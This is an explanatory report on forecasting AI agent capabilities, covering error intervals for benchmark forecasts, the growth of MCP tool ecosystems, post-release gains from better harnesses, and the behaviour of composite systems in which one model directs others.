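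Aschenbrenner expected agents to resemble remote workers by 2027, but he named no test, harness or budget, so scoring this claim will take judgement even in 2027. The evidence so far is mixed, since agents do well on many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects but fall short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee. His suggestion that such an agent might need a model only somewhat better than GPT-4 is even harder to check, because today's agents run on far stronger models. Their success doesn't show how much tools and other unhobbling would have achieved without those models.

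Cotra's ten predictions about particular tasks have a similar problem with budgets. In August 2026, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) estimated that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead. Cotra couldn't decide whether an agent could already organise a child's birthday party, since it might need more setup and spending than anyone would want to put into a party. Nobody had come close to having an agent organise a 100-guest wedding. Unless a prediction that an AI system "can" do a task states a budget, two people can score the same system differently.

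### An interval for a one-year forecast

Eight of the forecasts in the table give benchmark scores about a year ahead and have a matching outcome: three from Pimpale and colleagues and five from the survey. The root-mean-square of their errors is 0.67 in log-odds. If errors follow a bell curve whose width is known exactly, an 80% interval extends 1.28 times that far on either side. But the eight forecasts share only five outcomes, so the width is itself uncertain, and the standard correction for five observations raises the multiplier to 1.48. The result is

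0.67 × 1.48 ≈ 1

so a reasonable 80% interval is the forecast's log-odds plus or minus 1, which means multiplying and dividing the odds by about 2.7. For a 95% interval, the same method gives plus or minus 1.7.

| Forecast | 80% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27% to 73% | 15% to 85% |
| 70% | 46% to 86% | 30% to 93% |
| 90% | 77% to 96% | 62% to 98% |

The 80% interval covers seven of the eight outcomes and narrowly misses the survey's Cybench result. It would also cover the error of 0.66 in *AI 2027*, but that error built up in only a few months, so the interval isn't too wide.

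This comparison uses only five outcomes, all from 2025, when developers were rapidly expanding the training of reasoning models. The errors might have been smaller in a year of slower change. AI systems beat the forecasts by an average of 0.32 in log-odds. With so few outcomes, that could easily be chance, so it isn't a good enough reason to raise the centre of the interval.

The interval also applies only to the best public score. A forecast that doesn't specify the harness needs a wider interval, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet's two scores on SWE-bench Verified differ by 1.2 in log-odds.

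Some forecasters may do better by judging the width of each interval case by case. In the survey, about 130 to 150 people per benchmark gave valid 80% intervals. Epoch AI found that the share of these containing the outcome ranged across benchmarks from 70%, for Cybench, to 87%.

There are three numerical forecasts of time horizons and only one METR figure to compare them with, which is too little data to derive an interval. A factor of four in either direction would cover all three so far. For November 2027, the index gave 143 hours and the direct trend gave 272. Applying the factor of four to a rough midpoint of 200 hours gives a range of 50 to 800 hours. The choice between the two methods matters much less than this uncertainty.

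## Counting the tools that will be available

A forecast for late 2027 has to allow for tools that nobody has built yet. One approach is to count existing tools, project how many there will be, and raise the performance forecast along with that number. Researchers can count them because most developers now connect models to outside services in the same way.

### One interface for many models

According to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024), every new data source previously needed its own custom connection. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for how AI applications find and call outside tools. An *MCP server* is a small program that offers a service's functions as tools to any compatible application. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 8 applications each need to reach 500 services. Building a connector for every pair would take 4,000 pieces of software.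 With MCP, 500 servers and 8 compatible applications are enough. Models trained later can also use the servers that already exist.

Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, describe how a connection works.

1. The application contacts the server, and they exchange the protocol versions and features they support.
2. The application asks the server which tools it offers.
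3. The application merges the lists from all its servers and presents them to the model.
4. When the model calls a tool, the application passes the call to the server, which returns the result.

MCP standardises these messages, but it doesn't guarantee that a tool works well or that its replies are short enough for the model to read.

By December 2025, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all accepted MCP servers (Soria Parra, 2025, *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation*). *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of MCP's software kits in 30 days, up from about 90 million a month a year earlier. Tool calls measure use more directly than downloads do. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that calls from ChatGPT users in August 2026 reached 98 times their January level, though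 OpenAI was expanding its support for connected tools at the time.

### The AI Security Institute's count

The most detailed count comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) searched the code-sharing site GitHub for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star, a mark of approval from a user. It added servers from a registry called Smithery and checked two popular lists, which gave 73,338 candidates in total. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the descriptions, rejected projects that weren't real servers and extracted the tools from the rest. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026.

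The same model sorted the tools into three groups. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model, for example by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. Human annotators agreed with these labels 81% of the time.

The total rose from about 4,888 tools in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026. That is a 36-fold increase in 13 months, or a doubling every two and a half months. Monthly downloads rose faster, from 80,000 to 14 million.

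Action tools, which act on the world rather than read or analyse data, made up only 36% of the published tools, but their share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. Most of that rise came from general-purpose tools that operate a browser or a whole computer. The download figures are rougher than the counts of published tools, because Stein could match only 3,854 servers to download data and had to treat each download as one use of every tool on the server. Stein warns that the download figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

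AI systems also help write the tools. Stein looked for signs of this in each project's first month, such as a coding agent's settings file or a credit naming the agent as co-author. The share of new servers with such signs rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. The true share may be higher, since code copied from a chat window leaves no trace. However, a single settings file was enough to count a project, even if the AI wrote little of it. If a tool takes only an afternoon to make, its existence is weaker evidence that anyone needs it.

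Public servers can still give early warning of particular abilities. Someone published an unofficial Google Calendar server in December 2024. Anthropic added a calendar tool to its own assistant in April 2025, and OpenAI did so in August.

### Why the counts disagree

Guo and colleagues collected server listings from six online markets in the summer of 2025. They discarded placeholders, inactive copies of other projects and entries without working code, and judged 8,890 of the 16,950 listed servers invalid or low-value. In a manual check of 500 entries, their filter was 93.5% accurate at detecting invalid servers. They also looked for at least five source files, so the filter may have excluded some small but useful servers.

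*A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) counted GitHub projects that use or study MCP, including some that aren't servers. The latest count, AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs*, draws mainly on the official registry.

| Count | Date | Before filtering | After filtering | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | September 2025 | 16,950 listed servers | 8,060 valid servers | 48% |
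| Stein | February 2026 | 73,338 candidates | 19,388 servers with tools | 26% |
| Chidambaram and colleagues | June 2026 | 148,919 projects | 33,319 established projects | 22% |
| AgentMarketIndex | December 2026 | 78,140 listings | 24,806 with known installs | 32% |

The rows don't form a trend, because each counts something different. Counts can also include duplicates. The six markets in the 2025 study list a total of 47,426 servers, nearly three times the number of distinct ones. Public counts miss private tools, too. Uber has more than 10,000 internal services and a system that automatically turns them into MCP tools, according to the Agentic AI Foundation.

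The growth rate is uncertain too. About half of the projects that Chidambaram and colleagues kept were created between January and mid-June 2026, so the total doubled in about five and a half months. That is less than half as fast as in Stein's data. Extending Stein's count by ten months gives 2.8 million tools in December 2026 at Stein's rate and about 620,000 at the slower rate. The slower rate may be too low, because recent projects had little time to attract the users or contributors needed to pass the filter.

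Most tools account for little of total use. In AgentMarketIndex's data, ten listings account for 65% of all measured installs. Two of those ten listings name general software packages, so the 65% includes some installs that have nothing to do with MCP.

### Tools that interfere with one another

Adding tools can make a system perform worse. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* uses the term "tool-space interference" for cases where tools that are reasonable on their own reduce performance when a system has them together. In its example, a team of agents can reach GitHub through a browser, a command line or an MCP server. If one agent switches to another version of the code in the browser, the command line stays on the old version, so the agents may work from different files.

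Microsoft's researchers ran 1,470 distinct servers in 2025 and tested their tools automatically. They found 775 tools that shared a name with another tool, including 32 called "search". The typical reply was 98 tokens long, but one tool returned an average of 557,766 tokens, more than GPT-5 could read at once. Of 5,983 results that the servers had not flagged as errors, GPT-4.1 classified 3,536 as describing an error. Many servers require a login that the automated test didn't have, so users with logins would probably see fewer errors.

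Long lists of tools also make it harder for a model to choose the right one. OpenAI advised developers at the time to offer a model fewer than 20 tools at once, while a 2026 audit by API Evangelist describes a single server with 588. It helps to filter out irrelevant tools before showing the model the list. In *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), a test of agents that operate a computer, most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores fell when the testers removed the filter. These results come from 2025 models, and newer ones probably handle long lists better.

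But better models may not fix contradictory instructions. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) explains that MCP servers for Claude can now supply *skills*, which are instructions and workflows for using their tools. Skills may raise the success rate without adding any tools, but they also give a model more instructions to reconcile. Microsoft (2026) gives the example of an extension that tells a model to use version 3 of a software kit when the project's instructions call for version 2. The model may follow different instructions from one run to the next.

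The number of tools is a poor predictor of performance. Connecting an AI system to a company's payroll system for the first time may make dozens of tasks possible, while giving it yet another search tool when it already has dozens adds almost nothing. Performance can also rise without new tools. For example, mini-SWE-agent gets competitive scores on software repair with only a command line. Tool counts and benchmark scores might still be closely correlated, because both have grown quickly since 2024, but that wouldn't show that one caused the other.

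### Coverage and success

A better forecast starts from the tasks people want done:

share of tasks done = *c* × *s*

*Coverage*, *c*, is the share of tasks for which the system has a working, connected tool, and *s* is its success rate on those tasks. The formula assumes that the system fails every task for which it has no tool.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an office's system has the tools for 40% of tasks and succeeds on 70% of those.

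| | Coverage | Success with the tool | Tasks done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 40% | 70% | 28% |
| More connected tools, same model | 60% | 70% | 42% |
| Better model, same tools | 40% | 90% | 36% |
| Both | 60% | 90% | 54% |

If the model stays the same, the extra connections raise the share of tasks completed by 14 percentage points. If coverage stays the same, the better model raises it by 8 points, and even a perfect model could complete only 40% of the tasks. Making both changes raises it by 26 points, more than the sum of the separate gains, because the better model also completes more of the newly covered tasks.

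The second row may be too optimistic, because the success rate can fall as coverage grows. If the newly covered tasks are harder and the system succeeds on only 50% of them, and interference lowers its success rate on the old ones to 67%, it completes about 37% of tasks instead of 42%.

Benchmarks usually give the system every tool it needs, so they measure *s* with coverage at or near 100%. A forecast of 90% on a benchmark of office tasks would therefore mean 36% in an office with 40% coverage, even if the benchmark perfectly represented the office's work.

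Suppose a suitable tool exists for 80% of the office's tasks, the office allows the system to use it for 55% of those, and the connection works for 90% of the tasks that remain. Multiplying these shares gives the 40% coverage in the table. If developers built every missing tool, coverage would rise to about 50%. If the office instead allowed tool use for 85% of the tasks that already have a suitable tool, coverage would rise to 61%. A forecaster would therefore learn more about coverage in this office from its approval policy than from any directory of tools.

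A tool for the right service may also lack the function that a task needs. Chidambaram and colleagues cite a study of 116 official MCP servers in which tools that wrapped an existing programming interface exposed a median of 19% of its operations. A forecaster therefore has to check for the function, not just the service.

Many tasks need several services. Preparing for a meeting may involve a calendar, messages, email and shared documents. If the system has an 80% chance of being able to reach each one, independently of the others, it has a 41% chance of being able to reach all four. At 90% each, the chance is 66%. The last few connections can therefore make many tasks possible at once. Connections usually come in groups, for example when one company provides both the email and the calendar, so the true figures would probably be higher.

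To estimate coverage, a forecaster can sample 100 tasks from people's actual work and make a harmless test call to every tool each task needs. Repeating this every few months produces a trend. The forecaster should extend that trend in log-odds, since coverage can't exceed 100%.

### Whether general tools make integrations unnecessary

With a command line, a browser or control of the screen, a system can reach most of what a person can reach from a computer. A system that uses these well already has a tool for nearly every computer task, so the number of special integrations hardly matters. Stein's data partly support this view, since general-purpose tools made up only 14% of the tools but 45% of downloads. Stein also points out that counting public tools will stop being useful if agents begin to write their own as needed.

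Special tools have still made agents more reliable. In *OSWorld-MCP*, most models were more accurate and took fewer steps when agents that could already control the screen were also given these tools. Esfandiarpoor, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2025) add that such tools are easier to develop and maintain than graphical interfaces. The accuracy advantage may shrink as models get better at using screens, just as Claude models stopped needing helper tools to play Pokémon.

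More recent evidence comes from Neon, a database company that offers both a command-line program and an MCP server. *Neon's Agents Pick MCP Over the CLI* (2026) reports that agents choose the server over the command line, and that calls to the server have grown by about 14% a week since August 2026. One company's usage is weak evidence about which works better, since agents can choose only from the tools their users have set up.

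Permissions are a more lasting limit than reliability. A browser can open the payroll system's login page, but the agent still needs an account. General tools can be harder to approve, because a browser that can download a necessary file can also download malware. With a narrow tool, an administrator can allow one action and block another. MCP servers can also require confirmation. *Claude的MCP迎来升级* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, says GitHub's server can make a user type a project's name before an agent deletes it. Companies use such controls. Uber checks outside servers much more strictly than its own, and Stein cites a survey in which 68% of those deploying agents restricted them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervened.

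General tools can be used for nearly every task, but an organisation may permit them for a smaller share of tasks than it would special tools. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a browser could be used for every task, the office permits it for 40% of them, and the agent succeeds on 60% of those. The agent then completes 24% of all tasks. If special tools exist for 60% of tasks, the office permits them for 80% of those, and the agent succeeds on 80% of the permitted tasks, it completes about 38% of all tasks.

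The argument for general tools is much stronger when the user controls the permissions. A programmer on a personal computer can approve everything, and so can an attacker running an agent on their own machine. For those users, a forecaster can often treat coverage as close to 100% and focus on the success rate. An attacker may still lack access to the target's systems, but getting that access is part of the attack and so belongs in the success rate.

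## Estimating gains made after a model's release

Testers usually score a model once, around its release, but people can keep improving the systems built on it for as long as anyone runs it. To predict what a released model will be able to do in a year, a forecaster has to estimate this *post-release gain*, the improvement from new tools, new harnesses or light further training.

How much people can improve a model depends partly on whether they have its *weights*, the numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy can run and retrain the model.

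| Who | What they can change |
|---|---|
| Users | Instructions, tools, harness, budget and number of attempts, plus some training if the developer offers it as a service |
| The developer | All of these, plus any further training and the harness of its own products |
| Thieves of the weights | Much the same as the developer, but without its staff, its training data and perhaps its harness |

People who download an open-weight model can legally do everything with it that a thief could do with stolen weights. How much they can improve it also depends on their budget, because the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed range from free changes in prompt wording to methods that make a model about 100 times as expensive to run.

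Stolen weights may be worth less without the developer's harness. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a developer can train a model inside its own harness, and a thief would then need both to get the full performance. But the harness can leak too, as the code of Anthropic's Claude Code did by accident in March 2026.

### METR's 2024 study

In March 2024 METR published an experiment that aimed to estimate roughly how far a model's abilities could rise after a safety test, so that developers could allow for the increase. Aschenbrenner's figure of 5% rising to nearly 40% comes from this experiment.

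METR assembled 195 tasks in 12 groups. Agents had to repair faulty servers, write small web services, solve programming puzzles, estimate unknown quantities and answer hard questions using the web. Each agent had 500,000 tokens per task, by which point success rates had levelled off. METR had not used these tasks while building its agents.

| Model | Harness | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained GPT-4 | Basic, with an example of agent behaviour in the prompt | 5% ± 2 |
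| GPT-4, June 2023 version | Basic | 30% ± 6 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | More tools and better action selection | 38% ± 6 |

The basic harness let the model run commands and Python programs. The best harness added tools for structured reasoning, editing files, browsing and reading images, and had the model propose eight actions at every step. A second copy of GPT-4, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings of actions, chose one of the eight.

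OpenAI's further training multiplied the odds of success by about 8, a gain about as large as that from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best harness. METR's improvements multiplied the odds by about 1.4, which was not a statistically significant gain. Treating the scores before and after these improvements as separate samples gives an interval for the gain of about zero to 16 points, so the data are consistent with anything from no gain to a doubling of the odds.

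METR tentatively concluded that an agent's ability is hard to raise dramatically once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent. The 8-point gain is more relevant to forecasting post-release gains than the 25-point gain from OpenAI's training, because part of that training came before GPT-4's public release in March 2023.

METR warned that its estimates could be wrong in either direction. It chose tasks that were neither trivial nor impossible for the agents, which exaggerates the differences between them. It also spent only a day or two prompting the pretrained model, so the 5% starting point is probably too low. But dangerous tasks may be further from what OpenAI trained GPT-4 to do, which would leave more room for easy gains. METR could train GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, and it left out obvious techniques such as training the agent on human demonstrations.

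With the same model, two open-source harnesses did noticeably worse than METR's basic one. A tester who had started with either would have recorded a lower first score and a larger gain later.

### Later estimates

Most later estimates are larger, often because they start from weaker systems. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 scored between 2.7% and 28.3% on SWE-bench Lite, an easier set of software repairs, which is an odds ratio of 14. The low score came from an early harness built around retrieving relevant text, and the high score from a harness called CodeR. OpenAI doesn't say which version of GPT-4 produced either score, so some of the difference may come from a change of model. OpenAI concluded that developers should keep testing a model after training because outsiders keep building better harnesses.

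The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks a similar gap over time, again on software repairs. It compares the strongest model in a simple loop with the strongest system that used an outside harness. Outside harnesses helped most in late 2024, when they raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Even the newest models in the simple loop did not match the best system from the previous generation, so harness work improved results on that benchmark more than a new generation of models did. The gap later narrowed, but AISI can't tell whether harnesses had begun to matter less, scores were nearing the maximum, or harness builders had not yet caught up with the newest models.

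In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how much an attacker could improve a fixed starting agent, built on an open model with 32 billion parameters, using a small amount of computing. With eight hours on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, the agent's success rate on exercises from a high-school hacking competition rose by more than 40% in relative terms. The corresponding odds ratio depends on the starting score. A 40% relative rise from 20% to 28% gives an odds ratio of 1.6, while one from 50% to 70% gives 2.3.

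AI systems can now do some of the work of improving a released model. *MLExpert* (2026) gave AI models up to four hours to write a better harness for GPT-4.1 nano, a small model from April 2025. On competition mathematics problems from years not used for tuning, Kimi K3's harness scored 40.0%. A harness by a model trained for this kind of engineering scored 38.1%, made about 59% fewer calls to GPT-4.1 nano than Kimi K3's did, and beat a simple majority vote over five answers. How much an old model gains after release therefore depends partly on how good newer models become at improving it.

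Agents can also do the further training. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), agents raised the average score of several pretrained models from 7.5% to between 10% and 12% in one hour, and higher with more time. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, working in Codex, raised it to 19.7%. Like METR's 5%, these gains are measured from pretrained models, so they partly repeat the gains developers make before release. Zhang and colleagues found that pretrained models already score close to the attainable maximum on tests of knowledge but well below it on mathematics and following instructions, where such training has more room to raise scores.

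### Histories of a single model

The ideal evidence would be a *frozen-model history*, a month-by-month record of the best score anyone has reached with one unchanged model. No study seems to have published one, so for now forecasters have only pairs of scores for the same model. Gundlach and colleagues had too little data over time to say how harnesses had improved. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) proposes a future experiment that would hold a model fixed and add harness features one at a time.

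| Model and test | Comparison | Scores | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, METR's 195 tasks | Basic harness and METR's best | 30% and 38% | 1.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SWE-bench Verified | Simple harness and best public system | 33% and 62% | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC-AGI-3 | Official harness and OpenAI's settings | 7.8% and about 23% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, CORE-Bench Hard | CORE-Agent and Claude Code | 42% and 78% | 4.8 |
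| GPT-4, SWE-bench Lite | Worst and best harness | 2.7% and 28.3% | 14 |

The middle value, 3.6, would be a poor forecast for a new model because people tend to publish such comparisons when the difference is striking. METR set out to measure how much it could add, however small the gain, and found the smallest gain in the table.

Academic papers are unlikely to fill the gap. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. For 12,668 of them, it could compare the best model in the paper with the best one publicly available at the time of the test, using Epoch AI's capability index. The median lag was 10.45 points and was growing by about 4 points a year. (Starace quotes 10.85 points, from an earlier version.) Epoch AI reports that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September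 2024, so 10.45 points is about nine months of progress.

The size of that gap is uncertain because most papers don't say when the tests took place. Gringras and Salahshoor assumed they took place 180 days before publication. The median gap rises to 14.84 points if the delay is assumed to be zero, and falls to 3.83 if it is assumed to be a year. Among the 746 papers that gave a test date and could be scored, the median gap was 3.52 points, or three months.

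Gringras and Salahshoor's audit measures which models researchers chose to test, not how much any model improved after release, so a forecaster shouldn't use it to justify adding nine months of progress to a model's first score. The audit is more useful for showing how much detail papers leave out. Among the 4,766 papers available in full text, only 5.6% of those on models that can use tools disclosed whether the model had any. About 1% reported every setting that applied. Without those details, readers can't tell whether a later, higher score came from a better harness. A forecaster will usually have to build histories from leaderboards and developers' documents instead.

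### Whether well-trained models leave little to gain

Developers now train models so thoroughly to reason and use tools that outsiders may be able to add very little after release. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) reports that asking GPT-4o to reason step by step changed its results by between −1.2% and zero, perhaps because training had already taught it to do so. When METR compared harnesses in February 2026, Opus 4.5 did no better in Claude Code than in a simple loop. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* also gives a mathematical reason to expect a limit, proving that repeated revisions must eventually stop producing gains if quality has a maximum.

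But the proof doesn't establish how high the limit is or how soon people will reach it, and it allows for sudden jumps along the way. Testers have also underestimated recent, well-trained models, including GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 and Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a set of harder software tasks, found notable improvements when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models ran in their developers' harnesses instead of mini-SWE-agent. At the same reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 made 1.5 to 2 times as many tool calls in those harnesses.

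Even when two harnesses score the same, a better one may be possible. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% on CORE-Bench tasks in each of two harnesses, but the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Since the totals were equal, each harness must have solved six tasks that the other failed, so together they solved 38 of the 39. Some of the differences are probably due to chance, but a harness that combined the strengths of both might score well above 82%.

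The evidence fits a skewed distribution, in which most well-tested models gain little and a few gain a lot. The size of the gain depends heavily on how good the first test was, which testers often can't judge at the time. A forecast should therefore give a range with a long upper end and treat the quality of the first test separately.

### Building a distribution

A forecaster can build such a distribution as follows.

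1. Choose a benchmark and collect dated scores for several older models, recording the exact version, harness and budget.
2. Note the best score reached by 6 and 12 months after release. Rerun the winning system, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck.
3. End each history at the last serious attempt. A lack of new scores after that may only mean that people had moved on to another model.
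4. Run each old model in a good harness from the time of its release, to estimate what a careful first test would have found.
5. Convert the gain over that careful score to an odds ratio, and take its natural logarithm.
6. Fit a typical gain and a spread for each number of months since release.
7. For the new model, first correct its score for any weakness in the first test, then add the gain.

The five histories below are invented. The odds ratios start from the careful test.

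| Model | First test | Careful test | Best at 6 months | Best at 12 months | Odds ratio at 6 months | Odds ratio at 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 62.4% | 63.5% | 1.11 | 1.16 |
| B | 50% | 50% | 53.2% | 55.0% | 1.14 | 1.22 |
| C | 28% | 40% | 44.9% | 47.4% | 1.22 | 1.35 |
| D | 45% | 45% | 52.5% | 56.2% | 1.35 | 1.57 |
| E | 24% | 35% | 44.5% | 49.5% | 1.49 | 1.82 |

Counting from model E's first test would give an odds ratio of 3.1 at 12 months instead of 1.82, but much of that gain was available on the day of release.

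In log-odds, the 12-month gains are 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60. The larger gains are further apart, so a geometric mean describes them better than an ordinary average. It is 0.30 at 12 months and 0.20 at 6 months. (The forecaster would have to count a model with no gain separately, because zero has no logarithm.) A curve that flattens with time fits both values:

typical gain after *t* months = 0.4 × (1 − 2<sup>−*t*/6</sup>)

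The curve gives 0.35 at 18 months and never exceeds 0.4. Its flattening is an assumption, because two points can't establish a curve's shape, but it is consistent with the proof that gains must eventually stop.

The five gains at 12 months typically differ from 0.30 by a factor of about 1.8. Dividing and multiplying 0.30 by 2.6, which includes a correction for having only five histories, gives an 80% interval of 0.12 to 0.78. Now suppose a new model scores 50% in its first test.

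| First test of the new model | Corrected score at release | Expected best score after a year | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50% | 57% | 53% to 69% |
| Quick | 63% | 70% | 66% to 79% |

The second row adds 0.54 in log-odds, the average amount by which the first tests of C and E fell short. Without this correction, the forecaster would count every gain from the first test and get a typical gain of 0.42. The forecast would then be 60% in both cases, 3 points too high after a careful test and 10 points too low after a quick one.

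The correction is uncertain because it comes from two models, and the intervals don't include that uncertainty. It may also be too small for new models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested up to 12 leading models on seven benchmarks and found that a fixed token limit can understate newer models' abilities more than older ones', because newer models do more with a larger token budget. Testers can also put more effort into some models than others. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two models in its original time-horizon study and less on the others.

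A change in the tester's own setup can help with the fourth step. Epoch AI reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026. Running an older model in both versions would show how much its earlier score fell short, provided the newer version uses nothing that was unavailable when the model came out.

The histories of closed models show only what users and the developer have done with them. A forecast of what thieves could do with stolen weights is better based on a separate distribution of gains from open-weight models, which anyone can retrain. The upper end of that distribution should be higher if the thieves could spend much more on training than others have spent on those open models.

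## Forecasting systems whose tools are AI models

A *composite system*, in which one AI model (the *director*) calls other AI models as tools, can improve even if the director stays the same. Unlike a calculator, which will do the same work next year as it does this year, a specialist protein model or a second language model will probably have a better successor by then.

### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Invented example | What the forecaster has to predict |
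|---|---|---|
| A general model calls a specialist one | A language model sends a protein shape to a model that proposes amino-acid sequences | Two trends, which may have little to do with each other |
| A model directs copies of itself | One copy divides up a research question and the others search | One trend, plus the effect of teamwork |
| A strong model advises a weaker one or builds its harness | A leading model writes the program that runs a cheap model | Mostly the strong model's trend |
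| A provider replaces the model inside a tool | A search service moves to a new model but keeps its name | A trend that users can't see |

Specialist models can also follow predictable trends. While developing GPT-4b micro, a model for protein research, OpenAI found that performance improved predictably with model size and training data, as it does for language models. But OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* warns that computer tests of protein models often have limited value, because a model with better scores may not be more useful in practice.

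Hidden changes are harder to forecast. For *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), the biosecurity group SecureBio repeatedly sent the same biology prompts to models from ten developers between 6 October and 5 November. Most scores stayed flat, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. The test measures refusals rather than ability. A new safety filter could cause such a jump as easily as a new model, and either would have the same effect on a system that relies on those answers.

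### When success rates multiply

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a director gives a tool the right instructions on 80% of tasks, and that the tool then does its part correctly 50% of the time. If both have to succeed and their failures are independent, then

success = director's rate × tool's rate = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40

The same multiplication applied to the hospital rotas, but the solver there did not change. If a new version of this tool succeeds 75% of the time, the system will succeed 60% of the time with the same director. With the old tool, the system would succeed only 50% of the time even if the director were perfect.

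The forecast should therefore include both trends. In the next table, the director's log-odds improve by 1.2 a year and the tool's by 0.6.

| | Director | Tool | System | System if the tool never improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 80% | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| In one year | 93% | 65% | 60% | 47% |
| In two years | 98% | 77% | 75% | 49% |

A forecaster who followed only the director would expect the system to level off just below 50%. The system would pass that level within a year, even though its tool improves only half as fast as its director.

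A chain of steps can't succeed more often than its weakest step. If three steps have success rates of 95%, 90% and 50%, the whole chain succeeds 43% of the time. Perfecting the first two would raise that to 50%, while raising the last one to 75% would raise it to 64%. Once the last step improves enough, another step becomes the weakest, so a forecaster can't assume that the same component will limit the system for the whole forecast period.

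### Shared errors and second attempts

The formula assumes that the director and the tool fail independently, but two models trained on similar data may well fail on the same tasks. In the first example, if the director failed only on tasks that the tool would also fail, the system would succeed on 50% of tasks instead of 40%. If the two never failed on the same task, it would succeed on only 30%. Overlapping failures therefore raise the system's success rate when both steps have to succeed.

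A model that checks another model's work will approve its mistakes if the two have the same blind spots. Suppose the director can call the tool up to three times, always accepts a correct result, and rejects some share of the wrong ones.

| Wrong results that the director catches | Tool's rate after up to three tries | System |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 40% |
| 20% | 56% | 44% |
| 80% | 78% | 62% |
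| All | 88% | 70% |

Good checking improves the system more here than the better tool did. But the table assumes that tries are independent, whereas Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs in METR's data were far from independent. If this tool always fails on the same half of the tasks, retrying doesn't help and the system stays at 40%.

A director may also do the tool's work itself when the tool fails. The system can then perform better than its weakest step would allow, and the tool's trend matters less to the forecast as the director improves.

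### Harnesses that AI models build

*AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) measured how much a strong model can help a weaker one, usually GPT-5.4-mini, by writing its harness. The test had 3,900 questions from four benchmarks on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. Many questions depend on whether a character saw something change.

The builder worked in an ordinary coding harness such as Claude Code or Codex. It had the task's rules, 195 questions with answers, and sample code for calling GPT-5.4-mini. It wrote a harness for the task, scored it on those questions, studied the errors and revised it, using about five rounds of scoring on average. A person then ran the finished harness on the full test.

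| Setup | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, unaided | 0.488 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, harnesses by Grok-0.1 | 0.563 |
| GPT-5.4, a larger model, unaided | 0.619 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, harnesses it built for itself | 0.681 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, mean of all 57 AI-built harnesses | 0.763 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, harnesses by GPT-5.5 | 0.875 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, best single harness | 0.912 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, harness designed by people | 0.939 |

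All 57 harnesses improved on the unaided score, by 0.275 on average. Their average score was well above that of the larger GPT-5.4 without help, and the best harness also beat the unaided GPT-OSS-120B on all four benchmarks. The quality of the builder mattered a great deal. Harnesses built by Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.711 when it used its lowest reasoning effort and 0.856 when it used its highest. The number of times a builder checked its work against the sample questions hardly predicted the result.

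The starting score is suspiciously low. One of the benchmarks, MMToM-QA, has two possible answers to each question, so guessing would score about 0.50. The unaided GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.412. A model that does worse than guessing is probably misreading the questions or giving answers in the wrong form. All 57 harnesses enforced an answer format, so some of the gain may have come from fixing a poor prompt.

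Much of the rest is a supplied gain, because ordinary code answered many of the questions without calling GPT-5.4-mini. On BigToM, where the questions follow templates, code answered about 94% of them in the runs that recorded this. Harnesses that left more of the test to code also tended to score higher. In one run by Opus 4.7, code answered essentially every question and the score was 0.879. That score measures how well Opus 4.7 could turn the benchmark into a program, with almost no contribution from GPT-5.4-mini.

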